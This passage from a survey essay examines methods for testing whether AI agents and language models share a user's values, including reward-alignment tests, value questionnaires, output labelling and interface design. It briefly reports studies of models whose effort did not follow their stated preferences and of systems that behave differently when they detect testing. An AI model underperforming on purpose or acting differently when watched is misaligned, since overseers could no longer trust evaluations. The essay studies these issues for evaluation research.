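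The researchers tested the procedure in a driving simulator, where each question compares two paths for a car near another vehicle. They counted an agent as aligned if it agreed with a simulated person on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000. By that measure, the best tests were 100% accurate, and collecting more than 50 answers from the simulated person brought little improvement. One perfect test needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. These results do not establish how well an agent that passes would drive.

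There is much less evidence from real people. In a pilot study that used the researchers' own preferences, the test reached 72% accuracy at the most favourable value of ε. The researchers had tried to balance the set of agents so that guessing would score about 50%. To decide which agents were truly aligned, they looked at the best path under each agent's reward function and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a reasonable path never reaches.

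Questions that are good for learning a person's values may be too strict for testing an agent. Many of them compare two bad options, such as two different collisions. An agent that would avoid both can fail the test because it ranks them differently from the user.

Later work has made the learning step quicker. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn a shared set of base reward functions from many users, so a new user's answers only have to determine how to weight them. Each of 28 volunteers compared 15 pairs of responses from a language model. On 15 further pairs, the volunteers preferred a personalised response to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In a separate comparison, the method needed 15 answers when each question was chosen to reduce the remaining uncertainty, and more than 40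 to perform as well with random questions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the same weighted sum but argues that earlier methods make personalisation unreliable by estimating each user's weights as a single point. This would matter even more for a test, because an error in the weights makes the answer key wrong.

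It is also doubtful that these weights describe values. Shenfeld and colleagues' base functions measured qualities such as formality and conciseness. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tested nine language models on user choices that fit both a value and a surface feature, for example when every option that avoids harm is also written formally. When new choices separated the two, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. Similarly, if every kind reply the supervisor approved were also long, software might infer that she prefers long replies. A tester can guard against this by including a curt email that grants the extension and a warm one that refuses it.

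### One test for many environments

A test built for one environment gives little information about another, because the same weights may lead to different choices there. Brown and colleagues' second theorem shows that two specially built environments can be enough to test an agent for all environments that share the same situations and reward function, even if the available actions and their effects differ.

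The construction resembles a classic way of measuring how much someone values an outcome. It first rescales the user's rewards so that her best situation scores 1 and her worst scores 0. In every other situation, the agent can either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best situation or the worst. If later rewards are multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay and ε is 1, the allowed error in each reward is ε(1 − 0.9)/2, or 0.05.

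In one environment, gambling offers a 55% chance of the best situation, and an agent that shares her rating should stay. In the other, the chance is 65%, and the agent should gamble. An agent that does both must rate the situation between 0.55 and 0.65. If it chooses correctly in every test environment, its rewards are close enough to hers to guarantee ε-alignment in the whole family of environments.

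The test uses only two questions, but each asks for the agent's entire policy, so with 1,000 situations the tester has to check 998 choices in each environment. The tester must also know the user's reward function and be able to build any environment. The theorem is useful mainly as evidence that checking an agent's values can take fewer questions than learning them from scratch, since the best comparable learning method needs more policy questions as the number of situations grows.

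### Scores in place of a pass mark

A pass or a fail does not tell a developer whether an agent is getting closer to the user's values. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, also object that Brown and colleagues define alignment by optimal behaviour alone, although an agent that learns on the job will behave imperfectly for some time. Their alternative, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, scores how well a reward function reproduces a person's preferences between courses of action:

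(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that are ties only for the reward function, and Y is the number that are ties only for the person. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the add-on example, an agent with weights (1, −1) matches one of the supervisor's first two choices and scores 0. Adding a third question, on which the agent matches her choice of (6, 1) over (1, 0), raises its score to 0.33. A redundant question like this can change a graded score even though it can't change who passes a pass-or-fail test. The questions used for a graded score therefore need to represent the decisions the agent will face, rather than only the hardest cases.

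The coefficient has helped specialists write reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners adjusted eight weights for a simulated moon lander to match an expert's preferences. Landers trained with those weights landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% when not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of that difference is very uncertain. Those who saw the coefficient still made 44 adjustments on average. If people with advanced degrees need that many attempts to set eight weights, we can hardly expect ordinary users to write down their own.

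### Shared features

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person and the agent describe the world with the same features. They argue that the features can be as complex as necessary, that some robots can detect when they lack a feature and ask about it, and that an approximate match may still produce a useful test. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023), however, warns that a robot may infer the wrong reward function if it interprets a person's choices using features that differ from the person's.

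Such a mismatch can also survive a test. Suppose the supervisor considers it a loss of privacy when a company reads either her messages or her students' messages, but the agent counts only hers. The two will agree on every question about her own messages. Only a question about the students' messages would expose the difference, and a tester who hadn't thought of that difference would have no reason to ask one.

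Language models make the problem harder because they have no agreed list of features. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) took the features from a model's internal numerical representation of text. They inferred a distribution over weights by comparing the outputs of a model trained to be less toxic with those of its original version. The distribution narrowed over five rounds of data. When they used weights from later rounds to train a model, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original training signal. Weights from the first round produced repetitive, broken-off text, so acting on an early estimate can make a model's outputs worse.

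This is probably the closest anyone has come to reading off the weights a language model gives to different features, though the largest model tested had only eight billion parameters. A user could not compare those weights with her own, however, because she would not recognise the features as she would time or privacy.

### Rational choices

Suppose the supervisor's choice between (5, 1) and (2, 0) is changed to one between (6, 1) and (1, 0). The better option has improved and the worse one has become worse, so any rational agent that gets the original choice right must also get the new one right. A short test depends on inferences of this kind. It is unclear whether they hold for language models. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports, based on choices among 500 outcomes, that more capable models choose more coherently, which suggests that these inferences might hold.

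In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the inference. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 of those outcomes, ranging from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should pick a version at least as often as any less desirable one. On average, all seven versions kept this order in only 59.5% of cases, although the same models ranked the versions correctly 97% of the time when comparing them directly.

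The measure is strict because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the models' choices did follow the general trend. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest score, 80%. Reasoning raised the score for five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it. Larger GPT-5.4 models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones. Coherence also varied by subject, and religion and personal freedom were among the weakest categories.

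Models appear more orderly when the choice is purely economic. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that every model tested preferred more to less and that their preferences were rarely circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), though economically irrelevant details could still sway them. So a short test may work for trade-offs between quantities such as hours and money, but less well for the moral questions users may care about most. With a language model, it seems wise to keep some of the redundant questions and vary their wording and order, because inconsistent answers to them would show that the model's other answers are a poor guide too.

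### Honest answers

A test by question and answer also assumes that the agent will act on the preferences it reports. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found reason to doubt this assumption in seven language models. A utility ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted 94% of its further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were urged to try harder, judges preferred the resulting text 77% of the time, so the models were capable of writing better.

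The experiment measured effort, not choices made on a user's behalf. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. An assistant's choice between refusing and granting an extension is closer to those cases. Even so, a tester would do better to have the assistant draft replies to realistic requests than to ask which outcome it prefers.

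Realistic test requests help only if the assistant treats them as it would real ones. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that no finite set of behavioural tests can confirm alignment if a system can tell when someone is testing it, although such tests can still reveal failures.

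## Comparing a language model's answers with a user's values

A language model has no reward function that a user could read, so its values have to be checked through the text it produces. One method is to give the model a values questionnaire and score its answers as if a person had given them. The other is to collect the model's writing and label each output with the values it supports or opposes. The questionnaire is quicker, but labelling covers the outputs that affect the user, such as emails and advice.

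### Giving the model a questionnaire

The tester gives the model each item and asks for a number. Models are sensitive to the order of the response options. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents the scale both from high to low and from low to high, and averages the results.

Forced choices between values are an alternative to ratings. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) ranks the values of eight models from 366,120 such choices. Universalism ranked first in four models and security in the other four, and both ranked in the top three in all eight. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose universalism in 92.2% of its comparisons and power in 5.3%. Grok 4.1 Fast differed most, with self-direction second and power fifth. If commercial models are this similar, a user who puts achievement first may not find a much better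 match by switching providers.

Other measurements are less uniform. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) ranks achievement first for Claude Opus 4.6 and stimulation first for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although these values came seventh and eighth for Haiku 4.5 in the forced choices. The models are different, but they come from the same company, so I suspect the method explains part of the gap. By the paper's measure of distance, Opus 4.6 was 15% above the human baseline and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 186% above it.

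Value rankings also vary with model size, even within one generation. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests models acting as agents, one value that ranked first for GPT-5.4 Mini ranked fifth for GPT-5.4. A tester should therefore repeat a check whenever the provider changes the model.

It is also unclear how many separate things these questionnaires measure in a model. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analyses 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires written for people and finds that one component accounts for 47.1% of the variance between models. Ten value scores for a model may therefore contain much less information than ten scores for a person.

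### Labelling what the model writes

In an early example of the second route, *Measuring Human-AI Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Norhashim and Hahn (2024) repeatedly prompted GPT-3.5 with moral stories and derived a value profile from its outputs. More recently, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) used two models to label values in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. One model lists which of the ten Schwartz values a text involves. A second model then marks each listed value +1 if the text endorses acting on it, −1 if the text discourages acting on it, and 0 if the text discusses it neutrally.

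To label the email that refused the thesis extension, a labeller of this kind needs the student's request as well as the reply, because a polite email that cites a rule does not by itself show that someone in trouble went without help. With both texts, it should mark conformity +1, since the reply enforces a rule, and benevolence −1, since the supervisor could have helped the student but didn't. It should mark the other eight values as irrelevant.

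The check then multiplies each mark by the supervisor's centred score for that value, which was +0.5 for conformity and +1.0 for benevolence:

(+1 × 0.5) + (−1 × 1.0) = −0.5

An email granting the extension would reverse both marks and score +0.5. The check should therefore flag the refusal before the assistant sends it.

This result depends on the labeller judging what the email does and ignoring how it sounds. If the refusal opened with two sentences of sympathy, a careless labeller might mark benevolence +1. The refusal would then score +1.5, higher than the score for granting the extension.

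Marks of only −1, 0 and +1 would also flag refusals that the supervisor endorses. Refusing a student with a mild cold would get the same −1 on benevolence as refusing one with a family emergency, even though it opposes benevolence only a little. With graded marks, the refusal in the mild case could score −0.3 on benevolence, which would make the total +0.2, and the email would pass. But the labeller's grades would then determine how much hardship outweighs the rule, so the supervisor would need to correct those grades on a few of her own cases.

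### Choosing a distance measure

Once the tester has a whole profile for the model, they can compare it with the user's. Two common measures are the mean absolute difference, which averages the gaps between scores, and correlation, which measures whether the scores rise and fall together. The model that is closer by one measure may not be closer by the other. Here is the supervisor's profile with security added, next to those of two invented models.

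| | Supervisor | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conformity | 5.0 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| Self-direction | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Security | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Power | 3.0 | 3.75 | 3.0 |
| Mean absolute difference from supervisor | | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with supervisor | | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Model B is closer to the supervisor by mean absolute difference and Model A by correlation. Centring the scores would not resolve this disagreement, because all three profiles average 4.5. Model A ranks her priorities in the right order, but the differences between its scores are half as large as hers. Model B matches her exactly on three values but swaps her top two, so it is more likely to refuse the student. Model B might be the better adviser on whether she should take a post as head of department, because Model A gives power more weight than she does.

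Correlation is better when the order of priorities matters most, or when the profiles come from different scales, such as a questionnaire and a set of labels. It doesn't measure how strongly a model distinguishes between values, so a model that rates everything between 4.9 and 5.0 can still correlate perfectly with the supervisor's profile. Mean absolute difference, preferably calculated after centring, is better when the profiles use the same scale and the strength of each priority matters. In either case, the tester should also look at the gaps for individual values, because Model B has a high correlation of 0.93 despite making the one error that matters for this email.

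Such disagreements also occur with real profiles. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, Song and colleagues compared a questionnaire profile with one drawn from the replies the model was likely to write. The rank correlation was only 0.36, but a measure that gives most weight to the top-ranked values was 0.97. The two profiles seem to have had similar values at the top but differed on much of the rest.

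### ValueCompass

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same questionnaire in *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment*. Their framework, ValueCompass, has 49 value statements. Most come from Schwartz's theory, and others, such as interpretability, come from a review of 518 research papers on alignment. The questionnaire describes a situation in writing, education, public services or healthcare, and respondents rate how much they agree that AI should uphold each value.

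Seventy-two people rated two situations each, for a total of 7,056 ratings. Five models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Phi-3-mini, produced 7,840 ratings. Each model answered under eight personas that varied the gender and region of the people it was supposed to advise.

The average ratings of people and models correlated at 0.81. Both groups' answers supported AI upholding 38 of the 49 values but differed on the other 11. The models' answers supported AI choosing its own goals and seeking meaning in life, whereas people disagreed or considered these values irrelevant to a machine. The models' answers were also milder. "Strongly agree" was the most common human rating for 28 values, but the most common model rating for only five.

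*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a newer version, surveyed 112 people in seven countries on 56 Schwartz values and compared their answers with those of five other models. People often endorsed national security as a value for AI, which the models largely rejected. Agreement was lowest in India for every model. But the survey included only 16 people from each country, four for each situation, so the ranking of countries is tentative.

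The new version reports an F1 score, which reached 0.529 for the best model. To calculate it, the researchers reduce every rating to "agree" or "disagree" and treat "disagree" as the outcome to detect. If b is the number of values that both sides reject and m is the number on which they differ, then

F1 = 2b / (2b + m)

The formula does not count values that both sides accept. The fall from 0.81 to 0.529 is not evidence that models agree less with people than they used to, because the two studies used different measures, models and values.

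In the longer preprint, which Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) also titled *ValueCompass*, people rated whether AI assistants should uphold each value. The example prompt for the models instead asks how strongly the model itself agrees with the value, as if it came from a given country. This difference in the questions could have caused some of the mismatches, perhaps including national security.

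The larger problem for a personal value check is that ValueCompass compares averages. A model can match the average of 36 people without matching any of them. A user also may not want an AI system to act on some of the values she holds herself. The supervisor, for example, might value independence in her own life but not want an assistant that makes independent decisions. ValueCompass could help her only if she filled in the form herself, for her own assistant.

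### The gap between stated values and chosen actions

Both versions of ValueCompass take a model's ratings at face value. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested whether such ratings predict a model's choices. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

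Seven models then did two separate tasks. In the first, each model stated how much it agreed with a value in a given scenario. In the second, it chose between the two actions. The researchers asked each question in eight wordings and averaged the answers.

The statement and the choice conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs, depending on the model. The F1 scores look much worse, averaging 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, the best model, and 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo. They are low partly because models accepted most values in both tasks, and F1 doesn't count those matches. But if a model accepted 75% of values at random in each task, its statements and choices would still match 62.5% of the time, so a match rate of about 85% is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems.

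A mismatch between a model's stated values and its chosen actions isn't always hypocrisy. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly rather than give them "unwavering support" in every instance. A loyal person could do the same. Some of the gap is also probably due to faulty items, since 27 annotators who checked a sample of 90 actions judged that 88% correctly expressed the intended value or its opposite.

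Even so, the result is a serious problem for any check that relies on a model's stated values. The errors differ by model and by value, so a user who saw only the stated scores could not tell which ones to discount. In 82% of Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches, it endorsed a value and then chose the action against it, while 97% of GPT-3.5-turbo's mismatches were the reverse. GPT-4o-mini's largest gap in the Philippines was on choosing one's own goals, a value on which its gap in the United States was small.

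Song and colleagues used a test closer to writing to a real user than choosing between two prepared actions. They took real requests for advice or discussion and measured how likely eight open models were to produce each of five prepared replies. In an earlier study, people had rated how closely each reply resembled their own thinking, and the researchers used those results to identify the values each reply expressed. Two questionnaires of different lengths gave similar profiles of the same model, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the likely replies was only about 0.3.

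People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with. Song and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the wording of the questionnaire items, which reveals the value each one measures. A model can therefore identify the value and give the socially desirable answer each time. When the researchers disguised the items, the models answered less consistently.

Newer models show a similar shift. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 40-item questionnaire and then 1,440 questions in which two values conflicted. Benevolence scored higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, by an average of 0.64 points on a six-point scale. Conformity scored lower for nine models, with an average drop of 0.99 points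 across all ten. A questionnaire might therefore overstate how strongly an email assistant would favor rules when a student needed help.

No fixed correction to questionnaire scores would suit both studies, because their results differ in direction. All eight models that Song and colleagues tested scored higher on power in likely replies than in questionnaires, while nine of the ten that Zhang and colleagues tested scored lower on it in conflicts than in questionnaires. This disagreement is another reason to test a model on realistic requests.

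### Instructions and wording

The same model can also produce different profiles under different instructions. Zhang and colleagues asked models to side with someone who favoured a value, side with someone who opposed it, or answer neutrally. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score was highest when the model sided with the supporter and lowest when it sided with the opponent. This flexibility is useful for personalising an assistant, but it also means that a profile measured in an empty chat may not apply to an assistant whose developer has told it to protect the department's rules. The tester should keep those instructions in place during the check.

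Smaller changes in wording usually matter less. When Rakshit and colleagues varied the prompt asking GPT-4o-mini for its values, 92% of the answers stayed consistent. Averaging over several wordings, as both Shen teams did, gives a more stable score but hides any value for which the model's answers change with the wording. For those values, the range of answers is more informative than the average.

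### Rewriting a reply to fit a profile

Software can also use the labels to repair a reply that departs from a profile. In May 2026, Rakshit and colleagues published a pipeline that does this. An extractor labels the values in a draft reply. An auditor compares the labels with a target profile and lists which values are missing, overexpressed or contradicted. A planner turns this list into instructions, and another model rewrites the reply. The extractor then labels the new version, and the pipeline keeps it if it fits the target at least as well as the best version so far.

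The researchers tried this on GPT-4o's replies to 500 requests for advice. They measured fit with an F1 score averaged over the three labels, on which random labels would get about 0.30, and with this distance over the ten values:

D = (1/20) × Σ |target − label|

| | Original reply | One round of rewriting | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.451 | 0.539 | 0.577 |
| Distance | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.108 |
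| Human preference for the rewritten reply, ties excluded | | 68.0% | 65.2% |

The first two rows come from the same labelling system that guided the rewriting, so the rewriting may partly have tailored the replies to that system. The human preferences are better evidence because the annotators did not know how each reply was produced. The annotators favoured the rewritten replies, but no more after two rounds of rewriting than after one. With only 60 scenarios, that comparison is too imprecise to show whether the second round helped.

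Asking the model to reason before replying worked less well. With four steps of reasoning, GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.451 to 0.422 on the full set of 4,941 scenarios. Two of the three other models also got worse, while Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly. Correcting only the reasoning, and not the final reply, brought almost no gain, so checking the finished text seems more effective.

The target in this experiment was the model's own stated profile, so the results show that rewriting can make a model more consistent with itself. A developer could use a user's profile as the target instead, but the email example suggests that an average distance can hide a serious mismatch. Suppose the supervisor's target for the request is +1 for benevolence and 0 for everything else. The refusal scores −1 for benevolence and +1 for conformity, so its distance is (2 + 1)/20 = 0.15. That is slightly better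 than GPT-4o's average before rewriting, even though the email is badly wrong, because the eight values it does not involve count as matches. A check on single outputs should therefore use the largest gap on a value that matters to the user, rather than the average.

The rewriter may also add sympathy but keep the refusal. The labeller might then mark benevolence +1, and the pipeline would accept an email that sounds more like the supervisor but still refuses when she would not have. If the audit finds a conflict over the decision itself, the assistant should ask her before it sends anything.

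### Errors in the labels

Most of these methods use a language model as the labeller, and labellers make systematic errors. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 20 models name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models' first answer was right 68.3% of the time, and their top three answers included the right one 89.2% of the time. The task is hard for people too. Two human annotators chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts.

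The models labelled universalism as benevolence in 29.5% of cases, but benevolence as universalism in only 2.9%. This bias could spoil the check on the thesis email. A refusal that appeals to equal treatment for all students expresses universalism, but a biased model might label it as benevolence, the value the refusal goes against. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B made this mistake on 80% of the universalism texts, while Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model overall, made it relatively few times. The prompt named the values without defining them, so adding definitions might improve the results.

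More capable models may label values about as reliably as people do. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4's agreement with individual human annotators on short statements of values ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.40 to 0.52 between the humans. Random labelling errors largely cancel out in a profile built from hundreds of outputs, but not in a check of one email. A consistent bias affects both.

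Labellers also treat human and machine writing differently. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that people and language models drew from stories. When GPT-4o labelled the morals, it found none of Schwartz's ten values in 35.9% of the human ones and 2.6% of the models'. With Gemini as the labeller, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. If a check labels both the supervisor's old emails and the assistant's drafts, a difference in style could therefore appear as a difference in values, and the size of the apparent difference would depend on the labeller.

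One remedy is to derive the labels from people's values. *Value Portrait*, the source of Song and colleagues' replies, asks people how similar each reply is to their own thinking and correlates these ratings with their value scores. If people who score high on benevolence tend to identify with a reply, the reply counts as expressing benevolence. This method avoids relying on an annotator's opinion of what a reply means, but it requires hundreds of raters and works only for replies prepared in advance. A designer who needs to label new emails could first test the labeller on these replies.

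### Values missing from the list

A check can detect only the values on its list. Zhang and colleagues report that research in 82 countries supports Schwartz's theory, which suggests that its list of values is not simply Western. The studies that apply the theory to AI are narrower. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their seven-country version of ValueCompass focuses mainly on Western cultures, and they chose countries with large English-speaking populations. In the value-action study, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and DeepSeek were generally less consistent in African and Asian scenarios than in North American and European ones. Human annotators checked only a small sample of those scenarios, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the scenarios themselves.

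The first version of ValueCompass added interpretability and truthfulness to the standard values. Such additions help, but researchers will not cover everything that matters to a particular user, such as the supervisor's rule about treating this year's students alike. A labeller could mark each draft against the supervisor's own written statement of that rule as well as the standard values.

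## Showing users the comparison and letting them act on it

After a check finds that the drafted refusal conflicts with the supervisor's values, she still has to notice the warning, understand it and act on it before the email goes out. If she misreads the warning, or has learned to ignore warnings because one appears on every email, the student will still get a refusal.

### What to display, and when

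A display can describe the whole system or a single output. A profile of the whole system might be a chart showing that the assistant ranks rules well above care. The supervisor could read it once, when deciding whether to connect the assistant to her inbox. But a profile based on a questionnaire may not predict what the assistant will write.

Labeling every output tells the user about the specific email she is about to send, but she may get too many labels to read. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) logged 21,557 suggestions from a writing assistant used by 149 people, or about 145 per person for two short texts. A sensible compromise is to label an output only if it conflicts with a value the user ranks highly and would be hard to undo.

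When the label appears also matters. If the supervisor sees "conflicts with care" before she reads the draft, she may accept the verdict without checking it. If she decides whether to send the email before seeing the label, any disagreement gives her a reason to look again. The Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit used this order when participants chose between two charts before learning which one the AI had produced. Gao and colleagues list deciding first among the methods researchers have tried for reducing overreliance on AI advice. But deciding first takes up time that the assistant was supposed to save, so it suits a trial period better than daily use.

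The designer must also choose whether to show the user's values beside the system's. If only the system's values are shown, users have to remember their own priorities and make the comparison themselves. A side-by-side chart saves them that work, but errors in either profile can mislead them. Reducing the comparison to one percentage would hide how the designer chose to measure the distance between the profiles.

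The display can use words, bars or examples of behaviour. A sentence can state how much hardship it takes to outweigh a rule, but bars leave this out, as questionnaire scores do. Two sample requests, one granted and one refused, would give the user some idea of that threshold, though only for similar cases.

### Which explanations people understand

The most detailed evidence on these formats comes from robotics, where researchers have tried to explain a robot's reward function to the people working with it. Sanneman and Shah (2021) argued in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people can teach a robot faster if they can see where its reward function differs from what they want.

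*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of ways to explain a reward function. As the number of features in the function grew, people understood it less and reported a higher workload. Giving them the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features together, were the next most effective. In complex settings, they were associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

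This suggests that a user would learn more from a short list of an assistant's priorities than from watching the assistant and guessing what they are. However, the robotics researchers were explaining a known reward function, while a list of a language model's priorities is an estimate. Presenting that list clearly can make it convincing even when it is inaccurate.

Understanding what an agent values is also different from predicting what it will do. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) separates feature alignment (what matters and how much) from policy alignment (the resulting behaviour). Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) tested people on both in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*.

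The feature test compares two rankings. Suppose the assistant ranks rules first, care second and speed third, but the supervisor reads its chart as care, rules, speed. Each ranking contains three pairwise comparisons. The two rankings agree that rules and care both come before speed, and there are four different comparisons between them, so her score is 2/4, or 0.5. The policy test asks the person to carry out the task as the agent would want and scores the result as

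1 − (best − hers) / (best − worst)

with all three totals calculated from the agent's reward function. If the best route earns 10 points, the worst earns 0 and hers earns 8, she scores 0.8.

Sanneman and colleagues expected these scores to fall as an explanation's distortion increased, and workload to rise with its complexity. Distortion is the average squared error when someone predicts rewards from the explanation. Complexity is the amount of information the explanation keeps about the original cases, measured in bits. Suppose the assistant's scores for granting an extension are 1 for a cold, 2 for lost notes, 7 for a hospital stay and 8 for a bereavement.

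| Explanation | Groups | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distinction | All four requests together | 0 bits | 9.25 |
| By seriousness | Cold and lost notes; hospital stay and bereavement | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| By length of email | Cold and bereavement (short); lost notes and hospital stay (long) | 1 bit | 9.25 |

Grouping by length is as complex as grouping by seriousness, but it is no more informative than having no groups at all.

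The experiment used similar contrasts on a five-by-five grid where each square had a reward. Participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight coloured regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, and others grouped them only by position, such as in vertical strips. Participants then ranked features by importance, chose a route and rated their workload. Fifty-one people completed the study, and the analysis included 45. The table gives rank correlations for two grids, one with rewards that changed gradually and one with random rewards.

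| | Gradual rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature score | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| Distortion and route score | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.53 |

The very high correlations for the feature score come partly from the test itself, because a person who reads a misleading map correctly will give the wrong ranking. The route scores are better evidence that people could use what they had read.

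Forty-seven people completed a second experiment, which used colours instead of grid positions and required more complicated maps. Distortion again correlated with the feature score, but its correlation with the route score was not significant. A chart of an assistant's values might likewise teach users the assistant's priorities without helping them predict its decisions. Designers should therefore ask test users what the assistant would do with a few new requests, as well as which value it ranks first.

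Sanneman and colleagues generated their maps with the information bottleneck method, which chooses groups that maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

Here X is the original features, Y is the reward and Z is the group a case falls into. The first term measures how much information the groups keep about the reward, and the second measures their complexity. A larger β penalises complexity more and produces a coarser explanation, so a designer could raise β for a busy user and lower it for one who wants detail.

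Software can also choose the examples of behaviour. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) pair what an agent did with something it could have done from the same starting point, and show the reward for each. In their example, a car gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for an alternative path, which suggests that the reward function penalises swerving. Their method favours pairs of short, similar sequences of behaviour that have different rewards and start where the agent's choice matters.

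A neural network that learned from these pairs became better at predicting rewards for new behaviour, though not perfect. The network stood in for a human reader, so the result doesn't show that people would learn as much. The idea still suits the email assistant. Users would see where its preference changes if they were shown how it scores refusing and granting the same request at several levels of hardship.

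### Designing the whole interface

An explanation is only one part of an interface. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) proposes a five-stage reference model, which is a general plan for comparing designs. The first three stages take information from the AI to the user, and the last two take the user's response back to the AI.

| Stage | What happens | In the email example |
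|---|---|---|
| Data sampling | The system selects outputs for the user to judge | It picks drafts in which care and rules conflict |
| Visual transformation | Software turns the outputs into a form that is easier to judge | It adds the decision and the values at stake |
| Interactive display | The user can move between the summary and the original | She opens the full request and the reply |
| Analysis and interaction | The user explores and compares the outputs | She compares the draft with similar past cases |
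| Feedback | The system records her judgement | She rejects the refusal and gives her reason |

Shi uses the model to compare six interfaces. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, people ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this design collects much more information per session than asking for a single choice.

Two newer systems that Shi helped develop do more to make outputs easier to judge. Interactive groupwise comparison shows many examples of an agent's behaviour in a circular chart, where people select whole groups to compare. DxHF splits each of two answers into separate factual claims, links related claims and fades those less relevant to the question. Splitting answers in this way could also help the supervisor by separating the decision to refuse from the sympathetic sentences around it.

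The reference model organises design choices but does not establish which ones work best. It also treats feedback mainly as data for training a model. Feedback has a more urgent use in a personal value check, because rejecting the refusal should stop that email from being sent, whether or not it changes the assistant. Sampling probably has the most room for improvement, since none of the six interfaces selects outputs because they involve a conflict of values, and a random sample of the supervisor's mail would be mostly routine replies.

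### Displaying an AI's values in a writing task

Gao and colleagues tested what happens when people see a chart of an AI's values before they write with it. They recruited 76 Americans and 73 Indians through Prolific, an online research recruitment platform. Each person wrote two texts of at least 50 words. The first was about a favourite food or festival, and the second was either a piece about a favourite public figure or an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested continuations of up to ten words, which they could accept with the Tab key.

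The researchers obtained the "AI's values" by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey at least ten times each. They used the average answer for rating scales and the most common answer for multiple choice. The resulting bar charts showed family, friends and work as very important to the AI, religion as not very important and politics as not important at all. The AI also chose freedom over security. The three groups that saw the AI's values all saw the same answers.

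| Group | People | Before writing | AI-written share of text | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | Answered the values survey | 0.364 | 8.7% |
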